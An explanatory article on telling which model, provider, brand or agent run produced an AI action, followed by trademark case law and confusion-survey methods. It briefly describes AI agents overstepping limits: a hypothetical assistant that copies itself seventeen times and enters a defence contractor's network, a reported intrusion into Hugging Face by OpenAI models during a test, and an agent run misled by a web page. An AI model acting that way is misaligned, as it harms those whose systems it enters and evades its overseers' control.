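# Preventing confusion about which AI system or agent produced an output or action

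## What it means to know the source of an AI output or action

The source of an AI output or action is the model, company or agent it came from. A shop deciding whether to accept an automated order may need to know the source, and so may a customer with a complaint or an investigator looking into a break-in. The need has grown with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment service, so they can act as well as write. Several companies usually contribute to one agent, each under its own name, and outsiders see only a few of those names and can verify even fewer. Many of the remedies come from trademark law, which protects the names and logos that buyers use to recognise a seller, and from cryptography, which provides signatures that let one computer check where a message came from.

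### One wrong order, six answers

In this invented example, Ines's bank, Marlow, offers its customers a shopping agent called Hamper. The software company that makes Hamper trains no models. Hamper runs on Heron 3, a language model from Heron Labs. Hamper's maker buys access to Heron 3 from a reseller, Gridway, which runs the model on its own machines. Ines asks Hamper for one box of twelve candles, but Hamper orders twelve boxes from a small shop and charges her card.

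The question "who did this?" has at least six reasonable answers, and a fault in any of them could cause the same wrong order.

| Layer | In the invented case | A fault that would produce the order |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 3 | The model misreads "one box of twelve" |
| Serving provider | Gridway | Gridway runs a weaker model in place of Heron 3 |
| Product brand | Hamper | Hamper's code puts the number in the wrong field |
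| Agent instance | The single run that handled Ines's request | That run picked up a misleading line from a web page |
| Operator (the company or person that runs the agent) | Marlow | Marlow switched off the step that asks for confirmation |
| Principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) | Ines | Ines typed the wrong quantity |

The repair depends on the source of the error. If Heron 3 misreads the phrase, other products that use Heron 3 may repeat the error until Heron Labs changes the model. If the fault is confined to one run, stopping that run ends it.

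Real products have these layers too. The code-editor company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot added that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI's hosting platform under an authorised partnership. The brand, the base model and the hosting platform belonged to three different firms. Even the model layer has no single obvious name, since the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to a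 Cursor vice-president.

An agent's brand is weak evidence of which model it runs on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Most ran on models from the GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) or Gemini (Google) families, so rival brands can share a model. Nine let the customer choose among model providers, so one brand can run on different models for different customers.

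The agent instance is harder to identify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and the tools it may use), the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Two deployments of the same trained model count as one model, and a single configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. "Hamper" covers all of those processes, so finding the one that bought the candles would require an identifier for that particular run. Many companies could not supply one even from their own records. In a survey cited in *AI Identity*, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords programs use to call a service.

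*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session, because an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident or whom to contact to shut a system down. But it is not always clear where one instance stops. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in agents from other companies, after which some member of the group enters a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human and is all Ines needs to get a refund, from "thick" identity, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the right one.

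The operator and the principal are easy to confuse because the agent uses the customer's card and address. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, states that "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user". It would require every log entry to list the chain from the person who made the request through each agent, and to identify the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool and the authority in force. If one agent decided to order twelve boxes and another placed the order, a log that listed only the second would lead engineers to investigate the wrong agent. Other proposals make similar distinctions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes separate fields for an agent's model, provider and version, and treats the agent's identity as distinct from the user's authority. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for AI systems that write scientific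 papers, would record the model's name and version alongside the human operator's identity.

The law may establish who is responsible for an action without establishing what caused it. The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. If Marlow operates in Britain and the candle order breaches consumer law, Marlow cannot shift responsibility to Heron Labs. It still has to find out which layer failed to prevent another wrong order.

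The shop has the least information for identifying the source of an order. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature is a real counterpart to Hamper. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026), a customer presses a button on Amazon, and an AI agent buys the item from another company's website with the customer's payment and delivery details. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that one stationery seller noticed orders from email addresses that looked like gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon". Such an address suggests which company is behind the agent but doesn't show who the customer is.

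A shop that receives no such clue cannot easily trace an order to its source, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The party on the receiving end sees what the agent did but not the model calls behind it. The company hosting the model sees the calls and the account that paid for them, but not what the agent did with the answers. In the candle case, the shop has an order and Gridway has a log, and neither can match them without the other's record.

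### How the answer goes wrong

*Impersonation* means presenting a system or agent as one from another source. A scraper that wants the shop's price list might call itself Hamper. A program ordinarily identifies itself to a website with a line of text, the User-Agent string, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can copy it. The false name misleads the shopkeeper into admitting traffic that the shop would otherwise have refused. Hamper's maker is also harmed if the shop then blocks the real Hamper. Internet addresses are a weak cross-check, because an agent's provider often rents machines from a cloud company that owns the address and publishes it as its own.

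In *model substitution*, a provider serves a different model from the one it named to the customer, without saying so. If Gridway secretly replaces Heron 3 with a cheaper model, it deceives Hamper's maker. The maker then overpays, and its safety tests on Heron 3 no longer apply to the product it sells. Ines also gets worse shopping, even if she has never heard of Heron 3. Cursor did not tell customers that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but this was not model substitution, because customers who chose Composer 2 received it.

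*Identity confusion* is a model's false statement about which model it is or who made it, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Ines asks Hamper what it runs on and the reply names a rival of Heron Labs. She may then send her complaint, or a request to delete her data, to a company that has never dealt with her. A journalist or researcher who trusts the same reply may accuse the wrong company, or accuse Heron Labs of copying.

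A *false impression of sponsorship* arises when people wrongly believe that a company approved of a product or has a connection with it. Amazon's programme provides real examples, because it listed goods from shops that had not agreed to take part. The Decoder reported that a wholesale partner of the retailer Mochi Kids, whose contract forbade selling its products on Amazon, found the listings and contacted Mochi Kids with concerns. The partner had reason to suspect a breach, and Mochi Kids had to explain listings it had not made. A survey by another seller drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure shows that the complaint was common but doesn't measure how common. Amazon says the programme helps customers find products, brings shops extra sales, uses public information, and lets any business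 opt out by email.

The same listings also show another error, in which an output bears the name of an organisation that did not write it. Amazon's software generated the product pages, but the shop's name and goods were on them. One page for a vinyl sticker showed a photograph of trousers, which the seller has never stocked. Hitchcock Paper, a stationer in Virginia, received orders for a stress ball that it does not sell, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*. A buyer who orders from such a page naturally blames the shop. ConsumerAffairs' *Small business owner says Amazon listed its products without consent* reports that one Palm Springs boutique complained of refunds, confused customers and lost visits to its own site.

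### Marks and digital signatures

A mark is a name, logo or other sign that tells people who stands behind a product. *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc* (Marshall, 1975), a trial judge's ruling on batteries and lamps, explains that even an ordinary descriptive phrase can become a mark if the public comes, through its use, to associate it with a particular source. An appeals court later reversed the ruling, but its account of what a mark does is standard. Marks rely on memory, so Ines needs no equipment to recognise Hamper's name, and she trusts it because she or someone she knows has used Hamper before. Nothing physically stops a stranger from using a similar name, so the protection comes from the law, where the test is whether people are likely to mistake who makes, sponsors or is connected with the product. Marks also cover only the layers whose owners choose to display them,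 so Ines sees Marlow's and Hamper's logos but no trace of Gridway.

A digital signature does for machines some of what a mark does for people. The signer generates a key pair, which is two large, mathematically linked numbers, then keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and publishes the public key, *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes a short string *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends it with the message. The receiver's software runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* matches both that exact message and that public key. If someone changes "1 box" to "12 boxes" on the way, the check fails. Anyone can run the check, but producing a valid signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing.

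A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds the private key. To identify the holder, the receiver must get the public key from a trustworthy source, such as the company's own web domain. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures. A signature also covers only the layer that the key belongs to. Meunier and Major, whose design has agents sign their web requests, specify that a signing key must not belong to a particular person, to prevent tracking. If Hamper's maker signed the candle order under that design, the shop could confirm that the order came from Hamper, but would learn nothing from the signature about Ines, Heron 3, or whether anyone wanted twelve boxes.

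Marks are still necessary when messages are signed. A fraudster could register the name "Hampr", generate a key pair and sign every message correctly. The software would show a valid signature from Hampr, and a hurried reader would misread the name as Hamper.

### "Which AI?" and "AI or human?"

Much public discussion of AI disclosure concerns whether a person is dealing with a machine at all. The CMA guidance, for example, tells businesses to inform customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Practice falls well short of this. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents, and six used browser identification that resembled Chrome's, which makes their visits look like those of ordinary people. Even a clear label reading "this order was placed by AI" would leave all six layers of the candle case unresolved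 and would not help the shop find anyone to call.

An incident in July 2026 shows that investigators can attribute an action to an AI agent without knowing which model powered it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. But the company wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents", and it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or a downloaded one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. Chocron and colleagues observe that the attribution came only when the two companies' separate investigations converged, because Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack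 traffic to OpenAI.

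## How trademark law decides whether a name is confusing

If a rival launched a shopping agent called "Hampr", Hamper's maker could sue for trademark infringement under the Lanham Act of 1946, the main federal trademark statute in the United States. The plaintiff is normally the business that owns the name. Ines would have no claim under the Act, even if she gave her card details to the wrong company.

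Hamper's maker would have to prove that it owns a valid mark and that the rival's name is likely to confuse consumers about who makes or sponsors the agent. It could sue before any buyer had been confused. A court can issue a preliminary injunction, which bans the name before trial, if the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime, and if fairness to both sides and the public interest favour a ban.

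In the usual case of trademark confusion, a newcomer's customers think they are dealing with an established company. In *reverse confusion*, the newcomer is more famous, and the older company's customers think they are dealing with the newcomer. A small AI company faces this risk whenever a large one picks a similar name.

### The eight Sleekcraft factors

IYO sells an earpiece that it describes as an "audio computer". In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the designer Jony Ive announced a hardware venture called IO Products. IYO sued the following month on a theory of reverse confusion, and a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred use of the "IO" name on related products. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in December 2025 in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). The trial judge replaced it with a preliminary injunction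 in April 2026 in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2026).

Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decide whether a name is likely to confuse people by weighing eight factors from a 1979 case about two boat brands, Slickcraft and Sleekcraft. Other federal appeals courts use similar lists.

1. Strength of the protected mark. Conceptual strength depends on how little the word has to do with the product, so "Heron" is a stronger name for a language model than "Chat Assistant". Commercial strength depends on how many people know the name, and an AI company could prove it with user numbers, press coverage and search results. In a reverse-confusion case, judges compare the older mark's conceptual strength with the newer mark's commercial strength. "IYO" was conceptually strong and national press coverage had made "IO" commercially strong, so this factor favoured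 IYO.

2. Relatedness of the goods. OpenAI's side argued that "AI-enabled hardware" was too broad a category to make two products related. The Ninth Circuit relied on closer similarities. Both companies described their products as replacing traditional computers and as a more natural way to interact with AI, and IO's own correspondence called its product "competitive" with IYO's. For two software agents, good evidence would be that they do the same jobs for the same customers, or that people use them together.

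3. Type of goods and care taken by buyers. People who spend more time and money on a purchase are less likely to mix up two sellers. IYO's device costs $999 and requires a custom fitting and an ear-cleaning appointment, but IYO said that it was for everybody. Both courts treated the factor as neutral. A free chatbot that someone installs with one tap would attract little care, while a company that reviews an agent's security before signing a contract would take a lot. Neither case helps much where an AI agent does the buying.

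4. Similarity of the marks. Judges compare how the names look and sound and what they mean. "IO" and "IYO" differ by one letter and sound identical. Sound deserves particular weight for products that people talk to, because a spoken name gives the user no spelling to check. It also mattered outside court for Clawdbot, an agent whose developer renamed it after Anthropic objected to its resemblance to Claude.

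5. Marketing channels. Almost everyone now advertises online, so the Ninth Circuit gave this factor "little to no weight". Evidence of a narrower shared channel, such as the same plug-in directory, would be more useful to an AI company.

6. Actual confusion. Suitable evidence includes support requests, bug reports or payments sent to the wrong company, and consumer surveys. IYO had no such customer mistakes to show in 2025. The Ninth Circuit accepted its investors' reaction to the IO launch as a partial substitute, and the factor slightly favoured IYO.

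7. Intent. A defendant can infringe innocently, but knowledge of the older name counts against it. IYO argued that the people behind IO had learned of its brand and technology through several meetings and a product demonstration. In other AI cases, internal messages about choosing a name could be important evidence.

8. Likelihood of expansion. This factor matters when two companies sell different things but one may move into the other's field, as when a chatbot company plans a shopping agent. Product plans and job advertisements would be evidence. IYO and IO were already in related fields, so the trial judge called it neutral.

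Courts have no formula for combining the factors and may decide a case on only some of them. The Ninth Circuit said that similarity of the marks and relatedness of the goods are always important. In April 2026 the district court found that six factors favoured IYO, two of them only slightly, and that none favoured OpenAI.

### An injunction over a name OpenAI had dropped

By April 2026 OpenAI had told the court that it would not use the "io" name for AI hardware, and it argued that this left nothing to decide. The judge disagreed, because a defendant who stops voluntarily has to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. OpenAI relied on a sworn statement from one of its vice-presidents. IYO pointed to eight applications by a company called Weynorth Limited to register similar trademarks for computer hardware. OpenAI's side had objected to questions about Weynorth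 without saying whether it had any connection with the company. At the hearing, OpenAI's side said that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, but the judge declined to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules.

The Ninth Circuit held that IYO could sue before IO had sold anything, because the launch video was arguably an advertisement and a product was close enough to release. AI companies often announce products long before releasing them, so a name can cause legal trouble as soon as it is announced.

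The Ninth Circuit also read the original ban narrowly, as applying only to products sufficiently similar to IYO's audio computer, so "IO" remained available for unrelated goods. Neither ruling finally decided whether OpenAI infringed the mark. The case was set to continue after the April order, with fact-gathering due to close on December 4, 2026 and a case conference on December 17.

### Names that describe the product

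The eight factors matter only if the plaintiff owns a valid mark, a common problem in AI because so many names describe the product. An invented word, or an ordinary word unrelated to the product, qualifies for protection immediately. So does a suggestive name, which takes some imagination to connect with the product, as "Hamper" probably does for a shopping agent. A descriptive name, such as "Quick Shopping Agent", gets no protection until it acquires *secondary meaning*, meaning that buyers have come to understand it as the name of one particular source.

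OpenAI accepted in its lawsuit against Guy Ravine that its own name is descriptive. Ravine bought the domain open.ai in March 2015 and applied to register "Open AI" on December 11, 2015, as OpenAI announced its founding. The US Patent and Trademark Office found that the phrase described his service, which let people share information openly, so he registered it instead on the Supplemental Register, a secondary list for names that are not yet distinctive. OpenAI also failed to register its name, partly because it was descriptive and partly because Ravine opposed the application.

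OpenAI sued Ravine in August 2023, after he began offering an image generator and a chatbot, and won a preliminary injunction in 2024. Ravine appealed on several grounds, including OpenAI's delay in suing, but he disputed only one of the two elements of infringement, OpenAI's ownership of a valid mark. The deciding question was whether "OpenAI" had acquired secondary meaning before Ravine's first infringing use, which the parties dated to November 16, 2022. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one in *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc* (2024). By September 2022, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day with OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. The majority thought this usage supported an inference that a substantial share of consumers associated the name with "a single source".

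Judge Collins dissented. He thought the trial judge had asked which side acquired secondary meaning first, when the correct question was whether OpenAI had it by the date of Ravine's use. The trial judge had also relied on DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT together to call OpenAI a household name, although ChatGPT came out on November 30, two weeks too late to count. Collins added that a product's popularity is not the same as secondary meaning. This is a good objection for AI products, because someone can use DALL-E every day without learning who makes it. The majority did not answer it in detail, since an appeals court overturns such a finding only for clear error.

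In July 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc.* without a trial. Both sides conceded that the two names were likely to confuse customers and already had, so the judge did not need to apply the Sleekcraft factors to assess confusion. The dispute was about who owned the name.

Ravine lost on several grounds. The judge cancelled his registration because he had submitted false evidence that he was using the name commercially when he applied. The evidence was a screenshot of a message board called Hub, which did not exist then and whose comments came from his employee. He also had no evidence of secondary meaning. One of his later tools had at most 37 users in the United States.

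Even if Ravine used the name first, he used it for message boards and collaboration tools. When he launched an image generator called Boom in November 2022, he moved into a field where OpenAI was already well known. The judge compared the case with an earlier dispute over "ipad", a name that a company called RXD used for an online notepad in 2007, three years before Apple's tablet. RXD still could not extend the name to a cloud-storage service in 2016, because by then the public associated it with Apple.

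To decide whether the name "OpenAI" had acquired secondary meaning by November 2022, the judge considered what buyers associated with it, how OpenAI had advertised it, how long OpenAI had used it, whether others used it too, and whether anyone had copied it or actually been confused. OpenAI had used the name continuously for almost seven years, and five years is normally enough to presume secondary meaning. Its website averaged over a million visitors a month by April 2019. In March 2022, the first page of Google and Bing results for "OpenAI" was only about the company.

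The judgment has a weakness on the point Collins raised. The judge counted ChatGPT's success as evidence and dated its announcement to November 15, 2022, two weeks before its actual release. But the search results, the years of use and the DALL-E figures all predated the release, so the conclusion doesn't depend on ChatGPT. The judge permanently barred Ravine from using "Open AI" or "open.ai" for any AI product or service.

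Until the public associates an agent's descriptive name with the company that chose it, a competitor may be free to use the same words, and customers will have trouble telling the two agents apart.

### Outputs that display someone else's mark

A model can also produce another company's mark in its output. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with imitations of the photo agency Getty Images' watermarks because its training data included watermarked photographs. Getty sued, and in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) the High Court in London ruled that a few of these images infringed Getty's trademarks.

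Getty first had to show, for each version of the model, that at least one real user in the UK had generated a watermark. It succeeded for the early versions. For two later versions, SD XL and v1.6, the judge found "not one jot of evidence" of watermarks in real use, and inferred that Stability had filtered the training data effectively. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter for examples. Stability also held more than 243 million images that customers had made on its website, but Getty chose not to seek them, apparently because of the cost.

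English law assesses confusion from the viewpoint of the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed and careful but remembers marks imperfectly. The average consumer is a legal standard, and applying it does not require counting people. A court can find infringement if a significant proportion of the relevant public is likely to be confused, even if many people are not. Smith identified three groups of average consumers by how they reached the model. Some downloaded it and ran it themselves, some connected through Stability's developer platform, and some used a simple website called DreamStudio.

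She found a likelihood of confusion in all three groups, but for different reasons. Website users might think that Getty had supplied the picture. More technical users would know that the watermark came from the training data and would not think Getty had made the image. But they could not tell whether Getty had licensed its photographs for training, and many would assume that it had. Their mistaken belief in a commercial link between Getty and Stability was enough for a likelihood of confusion. A message from October 2022 supported her view that such mistakes happened in practice.

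Getty also argued that ordinary people would see the watermarks when friends or colleagues shared the pictures. Smith rejected this for lack of evidence. Users found the watermarks annoying and tried to remove them, and those who shared watermarked pictures online were mostly pointing out the oddity.

Stability argued that its users were responsible for what the model produced. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman quotes the judge's answer that only Stability had meaningful control over the watermarks, because it had trained the model and could have filtered the data. Sookman calls this finding complex and controversial, since in other disputes over online services, companies have not always been liable just because they built an automated system and could have prevented the harm. His objection is reasonable, but a user who asks for a picture of a Japanese garden does less to cause a Getty watermark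 than the company that chose the training images.

The ruling is narrow. Smith based her finding of likely confusion on three images with fairly clear watermarks. She found that some early versions of the model infringed the iStock mark, which belongs to a Getty subsidiary, and that version 2.1 infringed the Getty Images mark. The model produces a slightly different watermark each time, and some are only smudges, so one infringing image does not prove that others infringe. She could not say how many infringing images existed.

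In December 2025, in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. One of Stability's arguments was that it was illogical for a consumer to read the watermark as a sign of commercial origin. She replied that this credited the average consumer with too much analysis. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains that Stability's only remaining option was to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Smith did allow Getty to appeal on a separate copyright claim, which went before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

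In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, a New York case, the Toronto Star and other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models called Command. According to Sookman, the publishers allege that when a user asked for a particular article and Command could not look up external sources, it often made up the whole text. They also allege that Cohere used their registered trademarks in connection with the invented articles. In November 2025 the court refused to dismiss the trademark claims.

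This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a US judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The court did not find that Command had misled any reader or that Cohere had infringed a mark. If the publishers prove their allegations, they may have an easier case than Getty in showing that the name in the output resembles the real one, because a language model can reproduce a newspaper's name letter for letter.

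### What trademark law lets a product hide

Hamper's customers see Hamper's name but not that of Heron 3, the model it runs on. Three doctrines of US trademark law mostly permit this.

Under the Lanham Act, a mark can indicate the source of a product "even if that source is unknown". Buyers only need to understand that everything with the name comes from one source. Ines can therefore rely on the name Hamper without knowing which software company makes it. The same rule lets Hamper's maker replace Heron 3 with a rival model and keep the name, since trademark law does not require it to publish a list of components. If Ines liked Hamper because of how Heron 3 handled her requests, she could not tell from the unchanged name that the model had been replaced.

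Licensing separates the legal source further from the company that does the work. A trademark owner may let another firm make the product and put the owner's mark on it. If the owner controls the quality, the law treats the owner as the source. This is how a restaurant chain can put its name on restaurants it doesn't run. If Marlow, Ines's bank, sold the agent as "Marlow Shopping" and set and enforced standards for it, Marlow would be the source in trademark law even if it wrote no code and trained no model. Likewise, Heron Labs could be the source of a "Heron 3" service that runs entirely on Gridway's machines.

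A trademark owner can lose a mark by licensing it without controlling quality. In a 2002 case about wine, *Barcamerica v. Tyfield Importers*, the Ninth Circuit held that occasional informal tastings were not enough control. A model developer that lets any hosting company use the model's name should therefore test what those companies serve. Testing is harder when anyone can download the model, because a host may compress or retrain it and keep the original name. But the owner only has to maintain quality under the mark, not create a record that would let Ines find out which model handled her order.

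The third doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright in its television series about the Second World War expire. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them, and sold the result as its own production without crediting Fox. Fox and its co-plaintiffs complained of *reverse passing off*, which means selling someone else's product as one's own. The Court rejected this claim, holding that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means the producer of the physical goods sold, not the author of the ideas or content in them. The Court reasoned that a broader reading would let trademark law restore control over works whose copyright had expired.

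On that reasoning, Heron Labs would probably fail if it sued Hamper's maker merely for not crediting Heron 3, because Hamper's maker produces the shopping agent, even though Heron 3 supplies much of its ability. Moonshot would face the same difficulty if it sued Cursor for not crediting Kimi when Composer 2 launched, because Cursor had done substantial further training on the model, much as Dastar had edited the tapes.

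The Court said the result would have been different if Dastar had bought finished copies of the series and simply repackaged them as its own. A company that passes every request to Heron 3 and returns the answers unchanged under its own brand looks more like a repackager. But it is less clear how the rule applies to a model's answers, because *Dastar* concerned physical tapes and the answers arrive over the internet as a service. A contract with its customers would give Heron Labs a more dependable right to credit.

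*Dastar* also leaves more room to sue over false statements than over silence. A company that advertises a model as built in-house, when it is a rival's model renamed, may face a false-advertising claim for misrepresenting the product's nature or qualities. And if Gridway sells access to "Heron 3" but serves a cheaper model, it is selling its own service under Heron Labs's name, which is ordinary passing off. *Dastar* did not restrict such claims, so Heron Labs could sue, but to win it would need evidence of which model Gridway was running.

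## How confusion is measured with surveys

A company that sues over a name often has few real customer mistakes to show the court, and none if the disputed product is not yet on sale. It can instead hire an expert to show the product to likely buyers and count how many are wrong about its source. In these surveys, the source is the company that makes the product, sponsors it or has some connection with it. Two survey formats, both named after lawsuits, dominate in American courts.

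### Eveready: one product and open questions

In an Eveready survey, people see only the disputed product. They say in their own words which company they think puts it out, whether that company has a connection with any other, and whether any other company approved or sponsored the product, and they give a reason for each answer. They count as confused if they name the complaining company, its brands or its products.

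The format comes from a suit that an appeals court decided in 1976, in which Union Carbide, the maker of Eveready batteries, sued an importer of lamps labelled Ever-Ready. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, tells the history in The Trademark Reporter (2023). Only 0.6% of the people who saw the lamp named Union Carbide as its maker, but 54.6% said its maker also made batteries. Most did not know the battery company's name but seemed to think it made the lamp, and the appeals court accepted their answers as evidence of likely confusion. A survey about AI has to allow for such answers, since someone who says "the ChatGPT people" has identified OpenAI without naming it.

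Swann thinks 54.6% was too high. Eveready was so famous for batteries that the name on the lamp would have made people think of batteries whether or not they believed the battery company made lamps. The defendant's own lawyer had told the court everybody thought of batteries when they heard the name. An Eveready survey can therefore overstate confusion with a very famous brand unless the expert measures how often people would name that brand anyway.

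Asking respondents to explain their answers helps a little. In a dispute over the name "Facemail", respondents who answered "Facebook" said that the two names were alike. But people sometimes invent a plausible reason when an interviewer asks for one, so these explanations cannot prove that the name caused the mistake.

A survey that shows people only one brand name can miss confusion between obscure brands, because people can only name a company they already know. Hal Poret, who designs such surveys for a living, contrasts two situations in The Trademark Reporter (2019). In the first, the older company sells advanced weapons to the military and the newer one sells an ordinary consumer product under a similar name. If nobody in the survey mentions the older company, the result is accurate, because shoppers will never come across it. In the second, two little-known companies sell competing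 products. Shoppers may see both names on one trip and mix them up, but the survey won't detect this.

A survey can find confusion with an older brand even when that brand isn't the first that comes to mind. According to Swann, Poret tested an invented snack bar called Kixx against the cereal Kix and found 25% confusion, though only 3% of people named Kix without a prompt.

### Squirt: both products and a direct question

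In a Squirt survey, people see both products and say whether they come from the same company or from different companies. The format dates from a 1980 decision about soft drinks. SquirtCo, which made a grapefruit drink called Squirt, sued Seven-Up over a lemonade called Quirst. SquirtCo's interviewers played radio advertisements for both drinks to 152 women in Chicago, and 34% thought that one company made both (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*). Experts now routinely offer "don't know" as an answer, but these interviewers did not.

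The Squirt format suits lesser-known names that buyers meet close together. If Hamper and Hampr were both obscure and appeared in the same plug-in directory, a Squirt survey would reproduce what a customer sees there. An Eveready survey would be better for a new chatbot with a name like ChatGPT's. In a reverse-confusion case, an expert using the Eveready format shows people the older company's product and counts how many attribute it to the newer company.

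A Squirt survey tends to overstate confusion when buyers rarely see the two products together, because the question suggests a link. Sazerac, the maker of Buffalo Trace bourbon, sued over a wine whose label also showed a buffalo. Its expert showed people the bourbon and then a row of wines, and found 46% confusion. The winery's expert placed both bottles among others that a shopper might see, asked open questions, and found no confusion. The judge preferred the second survey because shops sell bourbon and wine on different shelves. In a dispute between the publishers Simon & Schuster and Dove Audio, a Squirt survey found 36% confusion and an Eveready survey found 6.6%, and the judge gave neither much weight.

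Experts now usually show people the older product first, then several products including the newcomer's. This makes the survey's purpose less obvious, but the choice of products can still influence their answers. In a case about food processors, the disputed machine was the only one of five without a feeding chute, and the judge compared it to the only bearded man in a police line-up.

### Subtracting the guesses

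Some people will name a famous company no matter which product they see. To find out how many, the expert shows a second group, the *control group*, a product as similar as possible to the disputed one but without the feature at issue.

The makers of PAM, the leading cooking spray, objected to a rival called Pan-Lite. Their expert, Hans Zeisel, surveyed shoppers by showing them photographs of six groceries and asking them to recall the brands. Of those who recalled a brand for the spray, 45% said PAM, although the photograph showed Pan-Lite. A second group saw a different rival, Mazola or Wesson-Lite, and 7% of them said PAM. Because this group hadn't seen Pan-Lite, Zeisel subtracted their 7% from the 45% and attributed the remaining 38% to the similarity of the names.

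The result is the *net confusion*. If *t* is the share of confused people in the test group and *c* is the share in the control group, then

net confusion = *t* − *c*

Both shares come from samples, so the result would vary if the expert repeated the survey with other people. The standard error measures how much. With *N* people in the test group and *M* in the control group,

standard error = √( *t*(1 − *t*)/*N* + *c*(1 − *c*)/*M* )

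The 95% confidence interval is the net confusion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the expert repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true net confusion in the population sampled.

The choice of control can change the result as much as the choice of people. If the control name is too close to the older mark, it also confuses people, and subtracting its result removes real confusion. With a control that differs in many ways, the expert cannot tell which difference mattered. A survey for the estate agency RE/MAX avoided both problems. It tested a rival's sign with red, white and blue bars, and 25.3% of people thought RE/MAX had sponsored or promoted the sign. When the expert removed only the red and blue bars, the share fell to 2.7%.

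### The IYO survey

IYO had no survey when it won its first order against IO Products in 2025. For the 2026 hearing, it hired an expert, Mark Keegan, who reported 62.3% total confusion and 24% net confusion. Net confusion is total confusion minus the control group's share, so 38.3% of the control group also gave answers that Keegan counted as confused. A share that high could mean that many people were guessing, that the questions encouraged people to assume a link, or that the control resembled IYO's brand too closely. In the last case, 24% would understate the confusion.

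The judge's order gives no group sizes. With an assumed 200 people in each group, the standard error is

√( 0.623 × 0.377/200 + 0.383 × 0.617/200 ) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14.5% to 33.5%. With 100 people in each group it would run from 10.5% to 37.5%, and with 400 from 17.3% to 30.7%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the whole difference at any of these sizes. But IYO argued that its result far exceeded a standard threshold of 15%, and the lower end of the interval clears 15% only if each group had at least 224 people.

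Courts have no fixed threshold for confusion. Beebe and colleagues write that courts typically look for 20 to 25% and sometimes accept 15%. Swann cites a leading legal treatise for a threshold of 10%. He would accept less from an Eveready survey and require more from a Squirt survey, though he concedes that no court decision supports this. Percentages from old cases are also poor guides, because neither the original Eveready survey nor the original Squirt survey had a control group. Union Carbide's 54.6% is therefore comparable with IYO's 62.3%, not with the 24% that remained in IYO after subtracting the control group's result.

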